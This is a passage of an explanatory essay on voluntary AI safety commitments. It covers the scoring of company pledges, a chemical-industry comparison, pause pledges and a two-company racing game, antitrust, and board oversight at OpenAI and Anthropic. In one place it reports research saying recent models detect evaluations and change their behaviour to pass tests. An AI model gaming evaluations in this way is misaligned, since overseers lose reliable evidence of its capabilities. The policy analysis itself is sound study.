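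The paper gives two averages for weight security because it lists Palantir, a data analysis company, as scoring 0% in one place and 100% in another. Weight security has the lowest average of any commitment either way. If Palantir scored 0%, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two out of three points.

Eight companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Salesforce cited its security bug bounty programme but got no point because it did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. The researchers suggest that unclear policies may discourage people from reporting flaws, since someone who probes a model without clear permission may worry about being sued.

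The 92% average is misleading because companies that make no audio or image models got full marks for marking AI-generated audio and images. Anthropic gained four of its 24 points this way, and without those questions it would have scored 20 out of 26, or 77%. The eight companies that make these models averaged 83.9%, which was still the best result for any commitment.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places. They averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other companies. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that signed two months later averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores provide little evidence about whether signing changed anything.

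### What silence proves

A zero in this study means the researchers could not find a document showing that the company had kept its promise. Companies had agreed to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, so a company might have excellent security and still score zero on it. Adobe said it red-teamed Firefly, its image generator, but got no point because it was unclear which risks the tests covered. The study therefore measures what an outsider can confirm, though it's easy to misread as a ranking of how well companies behave.

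How strongly a company's silence suggests a broken promise depends on what it promised. Companies have a good reason to keep quiet about how they guard model weights, because the details could help thieves. But at least one company published enough to earn the point on each of the three security questions, so total silence was not necessary. A reward for reporting flaws only works if people know about it, so a company that has published nothing about one has almost certainly not kept that promise in any useful sense.

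Earning a point does not prove that a company kept its commitment. Meta earned one on protecting children for its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The researchers gave credit for steps towards a commitment even where a company's other conduct worked against it. They doubted whether promises as broad as "protecting children" mean much.

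The two scorers agreed on 75.6% of the answers before discussion, which may be the paper's most revealing result. A main cause of their 117 disagreements, out of 480 answers, was the ambiguity of the commitments. If two people using the same documents and questions cannot agree on whether a company kept its word, the company can easily argue that it did.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments name a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. Commitments should suit the companies making them, since a pledge to guard model weights means little to a company that trains no models. Companies should also regularly publish what they have done about each promise. The researchers commend Anthropic's web page, which lists its commitments beside the actions it has taken, as an example for others, but note that it does not prove those actions were enough.

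### Responsible Care

Studies of documents cannot show whether voluntary promises reduce harm. To find that out, researchers need a harm they can measure and similar companies that did not make the promise, both of which were available in the chemical industry.

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded a few years later with a programme called Responsible Care, which required its members to adopt codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and handling chemicals safely. Members reported their own progress, and the programme had no explicit penalties for members who fell short of the codes.

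Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, worked. They compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996 using the Toxics Release Inventory, a US government database in which factories must report the toxic chemicals they release. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and adjusted for factory size and line of business. Companies that polluted more were more likely to join, and after joining, members cleaned up more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

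*Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, 2013) found that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants outside the programme, even after trying to allow for the possibility that the companies that joined had harder problems to fix. But *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, by the same two economists, found that the programme cut accidents by more than half.

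One explanation is that accidents damage the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If that's right, voluntary AI commitments should work best on risks that also threaten the developer. Theft of a model would badly hurt the developer's business, so developers probably need less pressure to guard their weights than to prevent customers from using the model to harm others.

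The trade association later required outside auditors to certify members' management systems. Similar certification seems to have helped under ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that, unlike ISO 26000, companies can be certified to. In *Covenants with Weak Swords*, Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities and found that the certified ones reduced their emissions more than the others did. Companies that seek a certificate may be keener to clean up anyway, which the researchers tried to correct for. ISO 14001 auditors check whether a management system is in place but do not set limits on pollution, and the main penalty for failing is losing the certificate. The study therefore suggests that even fairly weak outside checks are better than none.

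AI has no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory. Nobody keeps a public record of how many cyberattacks each model has helped with, so it is more important that outsiders can check whether companies keep their promises.

### Rewriting a vague pledge

Suppose the example company's website says, "We test our models thoroughly before release." To check this pledge, an outsider would need to know who must act, what triggers the duty, what they must do, by when, what the company will publish, who will check, and what happens if the company fails.

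The pledge gets two points if each of those seven parts is scored yes or no, as in the White House study. It has a trigger (release) and a deadline (before release). But "we" could be anyone in the company, any amount of testing could count as thorough, and the pledge doesn't provide for publication, a checker or a consequence.

The pledge also does not cover the company's actual problem, which is that staff are using a model that scores 60, above the threshold of 50. The company has not broken the pledge because it has not released the model.

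The existing rule in the company's safety framework is much better, but it scores only two or three. It has a trigger (a score above 50) and a deadline (before anyone uses the model), but it only partly specifies an action, requiring "stronger precautions" without listing them. The scores are similar because yes-or-no grading gives a vague trigger the same credit as a precise one. Graders should probably assess the pledge's wording as well as count its parts.

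A better version might look like this:

| Part | Rewritten pledge |
|---|---|
| Actor | The head of security is responsible for everything below. |
| Trigger | The duty applies to every new model, including models for staff use only, and again after any change that could make a model better at hacking. |
| Action | Testers run the 100-flaw test, with ten attempts at each flaw and the model's refusals switched off. If the model succeeds on more than 50, nobody outside the testing team may use it until the head of security signs a statement that the listed precautions are in place. |
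| Deadline | The test comes before any use outside the testing team. An order stopping use goes out on the day of a score above 50. |
| Publication | Within 30 days of the test, the company publishes the score and says whether anyone used the model without the precautions. |
| Checker | An outside evaluator repeats the test, inspects the log of who used the model, and publishes its findings within 60 days of the company's test without needing the company's approval. |
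| Consequence | If anyone used the model in breach of the pledge, the company pays 1% of its annual revenue, from money that an independent trustee already holds, into a fund for victims of cyberattacks. |

If the unreleased model scored 60 on 1 March, the head of security would have to stop its use that day. If the log showed that engineers were still using it on 5 March, the company would have to admit this by 31 March, and the evaluator would publish its own findings by 30 April. The company would then lose $200 million, which is between three and four days of revenue. That might not deter a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, but it would help the head of security refuse when a research team asked for an exception.

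The pledge needs to state the number of attempts because it can change the result. Suppose the model scores 60 with ten attempts at each flaw but 45 with one. If the pledge only said "run the test", the company could choose one attempt, report 45 and carry on. This is why it matters that five of the 12 frameworks in METR's comparison had no commitment on elicitation.

Paying the trustee in advance prevents a company from withholding the penalty after a breach. A company that only promises to penalize itself could later decide that the circumstances were exceptional, but it no longer controls the money once the trustee holds it. The evaluator needs similar protection, since a company could otherwise hire a friendlier one.

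The pledge also needs a rule for changing it, because the example company could otherwise raise its threshold to 70 next week. The company could promise to publish any change, with reasons, 90 days before it takes effect, and never to apply a looser threshold to a model it has already tested. The Seoul signatories promised to publish reasons for changes but did not promise advance notice, so a company could start relying on a new threshold before explaining it.

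### The case for loose wording

Companies have reasonable arguments for vaguer promises, since tests go out of date quickly. Once a model scores 100 on the hacking test, the test can no longer distinguish it from a better one, and a company required to keep using that test would waste its testers' time. Microsoft's framework similarly defends descriptive thresholds because they offer "important flexibility" while the science is young. The National Law Review likewise argues that regulations prescribing every technical safeguard could soon be obsolete.

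The problem may get worse as models improve. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour. A pledge that relies on a fixed test could then produce a reassuring score every year for a model that has learned to recognise the test. A precise threshold can also distort a company's efforts. If the threshold is 50 and a model scores 52, its team has an obvious reason to bring the score down by two points, even if that doesn't make the model safer.

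These are good arguments for letting the company change the test and the threshold, but much weaker ones for letting it change the rest of the pledge. Fast AI progress doesn't make it harder to name the person responsible, publish a result within 30 days or let an outsider inspect a log. The company could put the details of the test in an annex, revise the annex as often as it likes with proper notice, and keep everything else fixed.

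SaferAI's grades support this. On risk analysis, where the science is unsettled, the best existing practices taken together scored 39%, against a median of 17%. On governance, which covers matters such as who decides and who audits, the best practices together scored 75%, against a median of 20%. Companies therefore lag furthest behind what their competitors already do in the area that depends least on new science. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors, which large companies have long known how to do.

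Precise commitments also put the first developer to make them at a disadvantage. If it promises to stop at 50 and doesn't, anyone can show that it broke its promise, which no one can do to a competitor that promised only to be thorough. This argument is harder to answer than the one about changing science, and it may explain more of the vague language. Large customers could reduce the disadvantage by asking every developer for the same seven parts before buying.

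## Keeping a safety commitment when competitors do not

If a developer stops at a threshold as promised, a competitor may still continue past it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all made pause pledges, which are promises to stop developing or releasing a model if it reaches a threshold without adequate precautions. All four have since weakened their pledges.

### How the pledges changed

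In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. In a footnote, it warned of a "race to the bottom" and added that catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make such risk acceptable in its own. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic called the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

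Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. The company still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

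A close race in which some competitors are careful and others careless falls between these two cases, and Anthropic has not promised any delay in that situation. The July 2026 revision of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but it would be very hard to show that Anthropic had broken a promise to consider something.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported in July that all four companies had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases citing conditions about competitors. Its seven outside reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". The institute urged Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse the change, and urged OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the company's internal safety advisers. Axios' *AI companies retreat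 from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its worries. This is a reason to treat the index's grades with caution, but anyone can check the change in Anthropic's wording.

### The reasons for the change

Anthropic cites a collective action problem as its reason for easing its safety restrictions. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong precautions, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement.

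Competition was only part of the explanation. In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) also says that thresholds turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Some of the precautions for more capable models might also be impossible for one company to take alone. The research organisation RAND describes its highest standard for guarding model weights, which is meant to stop the world's best hackers, as "currently not possible".

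The last of these reasons is weaker than it looks. A pause pledge is meant for cases where a company can't put the precautions in place, so the difficulty of doing so is a reason to pause, not to drop the pledge. The case for dropping it has to rest on the argument about competitors.

Critics also complain that Anthropic led people to believe its policy was more binding than it was. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity says the policy always allowed for revision if other developers did not make similar commitments, though it was easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". A critic replied on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic staff had described the policy in just those terms more than a dozen times.

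Both accounts could be true. The written policy allowed the company to back out, but people relied on what staff told them about it. The new policy states its conditions more openly, but outsiders can rely on it for much less.

### A game with two companies

To examine the competitive pressure, suppose the example company has one rival of similar strength, and each has an unreleased model above its own threshold. A company "paces" if it keeps staff off the model until the precautions are ready, and "races" if it lets them use the model to build the next one. The table gives the value of each outcome to the two companies, in made-up units.

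| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Example company paces** | 3 each | Example company 1, rival 4 |
| **Example company races** | Example company 4, rival 1 | 2 each |

If the rival paces, the example company gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If the rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 1 by pacing. Racing is better for each company whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, when they could have had 3 if both had paced. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the leading developers' situation.

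Companies face each other more than once, though, which can change the answer. Suppose each company paces until it sees the other race, then races forever. Let *w* be the weight a company gives to the next round compared with this one, so a unit next round is worth *w* now and a unit the round after is worth *w*². The weight is lower if the company is impatient or doubts there will be a next round.

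A company that cheats gets 4 instead of 3 in the current round, a gain of 1. In every later round both companies get 2 instead of 3, so it loses 1 each time. Those losses are worth *w* + *w*² + *w*³ + … = *w*/(1 − *w*). Pacing is at least as good as cheating when this sum is at least 1, which is when *w* is at least 1/2.

Now suppose that cheating goes unseen for one extra round. The cheater gains 1 + *w*, and the losses start a round later, so they total only *w*²/(1 − *w*). Pacing then holds only if *w*² is at least 1/2, which means *w* must be at least about 0.71.

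A company with a weight of 0.6 would therefore pace if its rival would notice cheating at once, because cheating would gain it 1 and lose it 1.5. It would race if the rival would notice a round late, because cheating would then gain it 1.6 and lose it 0.9.

Pacing needs a higher weight when cheating takes longer to detect. Daily Sabah reported in June 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were each releasing a new model roughly every four to six weeks. If a round lasts six weeks and the only check is a yearly audit, a company could cheat for about eight rounds before anyone noticed, and pacing would need a weight of about 0.92.

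This is why verification matters for a joint slowdown. The example company's rival can see its public model, which scores 20 on the hacking test, but can't see its staff using the one that scores 60. Good evidence also helps prevent false alarms. If a company wrongly believed its rival was cheating, it would start to race and the rival would follow.

### Where the game is too simple

Even very patient companies can get stuck racing, because if each expects the other to race forever, its best response is to race too. Repeated interaction can sustain pacing once it has started, but it doesn't explain how two companies that are already racing would stop.

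Repeated dealings may also fail to hold companies to their commitments when it matters most. A company that believes its next model could settle the race, perhaps because the model will build its own successors, has little reason to fear retaliation afterwards. This is a serious problem because developers are already using AI to build AI.

With more than two companies, one careless developer can set off a race among all the others. The table leaves out the public, which bears some of the risk when companies race to punish one that cheated.

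The payoffs might be wrong too. If racing by both companies led to a disaster worth 0 to each, a company facing a racer would prefer to pace and get 1. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that varies the gap between two rivals, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize. Verification would help most in one of its four outcomes, where both sides want to pause but don't, only because neither trusts the other. In another, the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up, and that ends only when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe.

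Companies sometimes stop alone, which the one-round game does not predict. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Hugging Face break-in forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a post quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A delay of a few weeks is probably a much smaller loss than the game assumes, so these cases are weak evidence about what a company would do if safety required a year's delay.

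### Attempts to slow down together

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a global system for temporarily suspending frontier development, on condition that no competitor used the suspension to get ahead. Within days OpenAI suggested an international body that could "slow frontier development if necessary". Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute objected that these calls would take effect only if companies in several countries, including China, stopped together under verifiable terms. It added that nobody had defined what would trigger or end a pause, or who would decide.

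Conditions of this kind are reasonable in the game, where a company that slows down alone gets the worst result. A company also gives up nothing by announcing conditions that are unlikely to be met.

Staff at the companies then published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. SmarterX counted more than 1,300 signatories, and Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among them. The signatories asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible but did not promise to slow down themselves.

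In July, Hassabis proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the US securities industry polices its own stockbrokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by mid-September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test models before release. The comparison with the authority is useful only if the new body has similar powers. American law requires most brokers to belong to the authority, which can fine or expel them. An AI body that companies could leave freely would be closer to Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, whose members cleaned up more slowly than other companies while the programme had no sanctions.

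On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face break-in could have been catastrophic with more capable models. He proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside each company, setting common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and trying to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. He committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Pacing here means taking enough time to make models safe, not halting training.

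Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk responded favourably on the same day. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would change very little in the game above, where the danger comes from models that only staff can use.

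Governments were less receptive to a slowdown. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, reports that President Trump rejected the proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese side called it a "Cold War playbook". The White House accord later that month committed its six signatories to regular meetings on industry standards but set no limit on the pace of development.

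A limit on internal development would be difficult to check. The New Indian Express compares it with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, where they were harder to detect from a distance. A data centre training a new model looks much the same from outside as one answering users' questions, so checking the limit would depend on inspectors with access to the companies' records.

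### The antitrust obstacle

Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking the law. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They argue that the essay and the other leaders' replies formed an illegal agreement that would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite the July statement as an earlier stage of the coordination. They object only to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", not to a company that decides on its own to slow down.

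The plaintiffs will have to show an agreement to carry out the proposal, and public praise for it falls short of that. Musk's remark that research was unlikely to slow helps the defendants, but his suggestion that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public does not, because it is close to what the subscribers are complaining about.

An actual pact would carry more legal risk. If a court considered a coordinated pause to be a restriction on output, the pause would be illegal per se, according to Lawfare, so the companies could not defend it by showing that it made people safer. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it and notifies the others, who then pause work on similar models until the developers have dealt with the danger. The legal risk increases with how firmly such a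 scheme commits the companies, but companies in the two-company game need a firm commitment.

Amodei anticipated the antitrust problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They may have had different activities in mind. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller (2026) reads Amodei's request as covering talks about joint limits on how fast companies improve their models. Agreeing on such limits is much more like a cartel than sharing a method for testing models.

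Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration*, lists the main antitrust concerns as restricting output, dividing up markets and exchanging information. The paper also surveys reforms that could create safe harbours, which are defined kinds of cooperation that the law would permit. A safe harbour for sharing test results and security methods seems easy to defend. One for agreements to limit the pace of development would need closer supervision, since companies could use safety as an excuse to give customers less for their money.

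A limit imposed by a legislature would avoid most of this difficulty, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than a private agreement. It would also bind developers that refused to join an agreement. Amodei calls for legislation of this kind in his November essay.

### Are the warnings marketing?

OpenAI and Anthropic both announced in early June 2026 that they had filed preliminary applications to go public, around the time they started talking about a pause. The AI critic Gary Marcus told Daily Sabah that the talk "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing". Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, suspects that the largest companies are using safety to build "a wall or a moat" against smaller ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only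 established companies could afford to comply with the rules Amodei wants.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and questions whether the industry should police itself. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press, in the story the Los Angeles Times carried, that talk of existential risk distracts from present dangers such as military AI.

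Anthropic answered that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A post from Anthropic's side, archived by The Code, adds that the California safety law the company supported exempts developers below $500 million in revenue. It also says that Anthropic would slow only the best models, leaving competitors free to catch up.

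The last reply is the strongest because it deals with the main reason for suspicion, which is that an agreement freezing everyone in their current positions would benefit the leader most. In the game, joint pacing might give the leader 4 and the laggard 1.5, and a laggard that gets 2 from racing would refuse. Letting the laggard catch up makes the offer fairer and requires the leader to give something up. The laggard could then reach the same dangerous capabilities a little later, so it would still need the same precautions.

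The timing of the share sales doesn't show that the warnings are insincere. Executives can believe that their product is dangerous while noticing that saying so makes it sound powerful. The warnings also carry legal risk, since the subscribers' lawyers are now using them as evidence. A training delay confirmed by an outsider would still be better evidence of sincerity than another essay.

### A competitor clause for the example company

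The example company could face this problem the first time its rewritten pledge takes effect. If the precautions for the model that scores 60 took six weeks to put in place, the public model would still earn about $2.3 billion in that time, so the company could easily afford to wait. The research team would complain about the lost lead, since staff at the rival might be using a similar model the whole time.

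If the company refused any exception, it might abandon the whole pledge under pressure, so a narrow exception could be safer. Staff could return to the model early only if an outside evaluator confirmed that a named rival was using a comparable model without comparable precautions, and only if the company published that finding first. The company would still have to test the model, log its use and publish the score, whatever the rival did.

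The clause would be hard to use, because the evaluator would also need access to the rival's records. If the rival refused, the example company would have to wait out the six weeks. Anthropic's current policy, by contrast, lets Anthropic continue when it lacks evidence about competitors. The research team would certainly prefer Anthropic's version. The company would have to settle that argument before a model crossed the threshold, while neither side knew which rule would turn out worse for it.

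## Making directors and staff answerable inside the company

If the example company's research team and its head of security disagree about keeping a model switched off, the board of directors, which oversees the executives, is ultimately legally responsible for settling the dispute. How much weight the directors may give to the interests of people who own no shares depends on the kind of company.

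### What the law asks of directors

Most large American companies register in Delaware, whose Court of Chancery hears many of the country's corporate disputes. Gadinis (2026) quotes a July 2026 ruling that directors of an ordinary corporation must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization".

Directors can delay a dangerous model because a disaster would cost shareholders money, and courts rarely second-guess that sort of judgement. Their case for delay is weaker if the harm would fall on strangers and the company would never have to pay for it. Their duty to shareholders is strictest when they sell the company, because they must then seek the best price. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Gadinis says that Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter was so high that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had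 thought Musk the wrong owner.

Since 2013, Delaware has allowed for-profit companies to become public benefit corporations (PBCs), which name a public benefit in their founding certificate. OpenAI and Anthropic are both PBCs. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) describes the form as requiring Anthropic to "prioritise" its mission, but the statute only requires directors to balance the three and doesn't specify how much weight each should get.

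The statute also protects directors who balance interests badly. They meet their duty if their decision was informed, they had no personal interest in it, and it was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The July ruling, the first on the duties of PBC directors, gives an idea of how strong this protection is. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, ran short of money in 2025 and accepted a rescue that could give two of its lenders 85% of the company. Shareholders sued, saying the directors had not looked properly for a better offer.

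The court dismissed the case. According to Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties* (2026), the shareholders had challenged only the directors' attention to money, but needed to show that the directors had failed to inform themselves about all three interests. The last condition protects any decision short of corporate waste, meaning a deal so one-sided that no reasonable person would make it. An AI company's board that read a memo about hacking risks and then approved a release would almost certainly be safe from a suit of this kind.

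At least once every two years, a PBC must also give its shareholders a statement of how it has promoted its public benefit. The statement must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of its progress. The board chooses the standards itself, and the company need not publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its certificate or bylaws require it. If the example company were a PBC, it could report how many hospitals use its public model and leave out the unreleased one that scores 60.

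### Who can sue

Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they can also sue if their shares are worth at least $2 million, even if that is less than 2%.

Anthropic's flotation therefore made the threshold much easier for its shareholders to meet. The company began trading on 19 November 2026 and ended the day worth about $1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Two per cent of that is $26 billion, but at the closing price of about $97, a shareholder now needs only about 20,600 shares to reach $2 million. OpenAI is still unlisted, and a recent share buyback valued it at $852 billion, so its shareholders would together need about $17 billion of stock. An Anthropic employee with $3 million of shares has a claim under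 this rule, but an OpenAI employee with the same amount does not.

If somebody uses a company's model to attack a hospital, the hospital can't sue under the rule, even though the directors had to balance its interests. The statute says directors owe no duty to outsiders on account of the public benefit. Buying $2 million of shares after the attack would not help much, because Delaware generally requires shareholders who sue on a company's behalf to have owned shares when the directors made the decision, and any damages usually go to the company. The hospital might still have other legal claims.

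Anthropic recognised this problem early. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which explains the body Anthropic set up to oversee its mission, the company said the PBC form does not make directors "directly accountable to other stakeholders". Anthropic and OpenAI have each added their own mechanisms to address this.

### OpenAI

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the business that builds and sells the models. OpenAI originally proposed to remove the nonprofit from overseeing the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, objected, and in October 2025 they let a revised plan go ahead in return for a set of undertakings. The main ones appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and in a memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI:

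- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it.
- The company reports publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
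- California gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control or of the company's mission.

The rule on safety is much stronger than Delaware's balancing duty because it forbids directors to trade safety against profit at all. But directors still decide what counts as a safety question. For example, a board could treat a launch date as a purely commercial matter, even if an earlier date meant less testing.

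The undertakings also let state officials act on the public's behalf. California can take a dispute over the memorandum to a court in San Francisco. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". The hospital can't sue under the statute, but it can write to an official who might sue. Not For Private Gain's *November Update*, from campaigners who followed the restructuring, quotes the Delaware attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, saying that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

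Critics doubt that the Foundation will use its powers. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence of the nonprofit imposing its values on the business. The undertakings require only two of the Foundation's directors to stay off the company's board, so the rest can serve on both boards and oversee themselves. Those who do must attend annual training on the duties they owe to each board.

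OpenAI's nonprofit board used its strongest power in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because it believed Altman had misled its members. The dismissal did not last. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding Altman's return and the board's resignation. The dispute was not clearly about safety, but it suggests a practical limit on any board's power to remove a chief executive if the staff would leave too.

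Under OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, ordinary decisions start with a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff. The group recommends what safeguards a model needs, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The April 2025 update does not name the group's members, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. If Altman overrules the group and approves a release, the Safety and Security Committee can still stop it.

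The committee can only stop what it knows about, however. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who does not sit on the company's board. He may attend all board meetings and receives the same safety information as board members. The memorandum does not entitle him to information that executives keep from the board.

The committee's power over training is less clear. It oversees safety in "model development" and has a right of approval over the company's safety decisions, so it could probably object to a training run, but its explicit power to halt covers only releases. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra and paused training of its most advanced models. AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It is hard to tell from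 outside whether Jain, the advisory group, Altman or the committee made the decision.

Internal use gets less attention in OpenAI's rules. The processes in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how the company complies with new laws, apply only "in some cases" to models that only staff use, where the risk is that a model evades human oversight. The Future of Life Institute recommended in July that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before a model spreads widely among staff, not after.

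Who does the evaluating is also disputed. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and moved its senior people to other teams. OpenAI told ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026) that the team still existed and that its research leaders all reported to Jain. On either account, a lot now depends on one executive's judgement.

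### Anthropic

Anthropic has no nonprofit in charge of it. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single special share that lets it choose directors but pays it nothing. The five trustees, including Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, own no Anthropic shares.

The board has seven seats. As Ortutay explains, the trust elects three directors and the other shareholders elect three. Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes in the shareholder election, so in effect they choose those three. The trust nominates the seventh director, but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told the New York Times, in an article republished by The Irish Times, that recent changes had "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing how the company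 is governed.

The trust cannot give orders to Dario Amodei, the chief executive, or dismiss him. If it wanted to stop a release he favoured, it could ask its three directors to object, and replace them if they refused, but their three votes out of seven would lose unless the seventh director agreed. This might take weeks, and a company can release a model in an afternoon. The trust is better suited to changing the company's direction over several years than to stopping a particular model.

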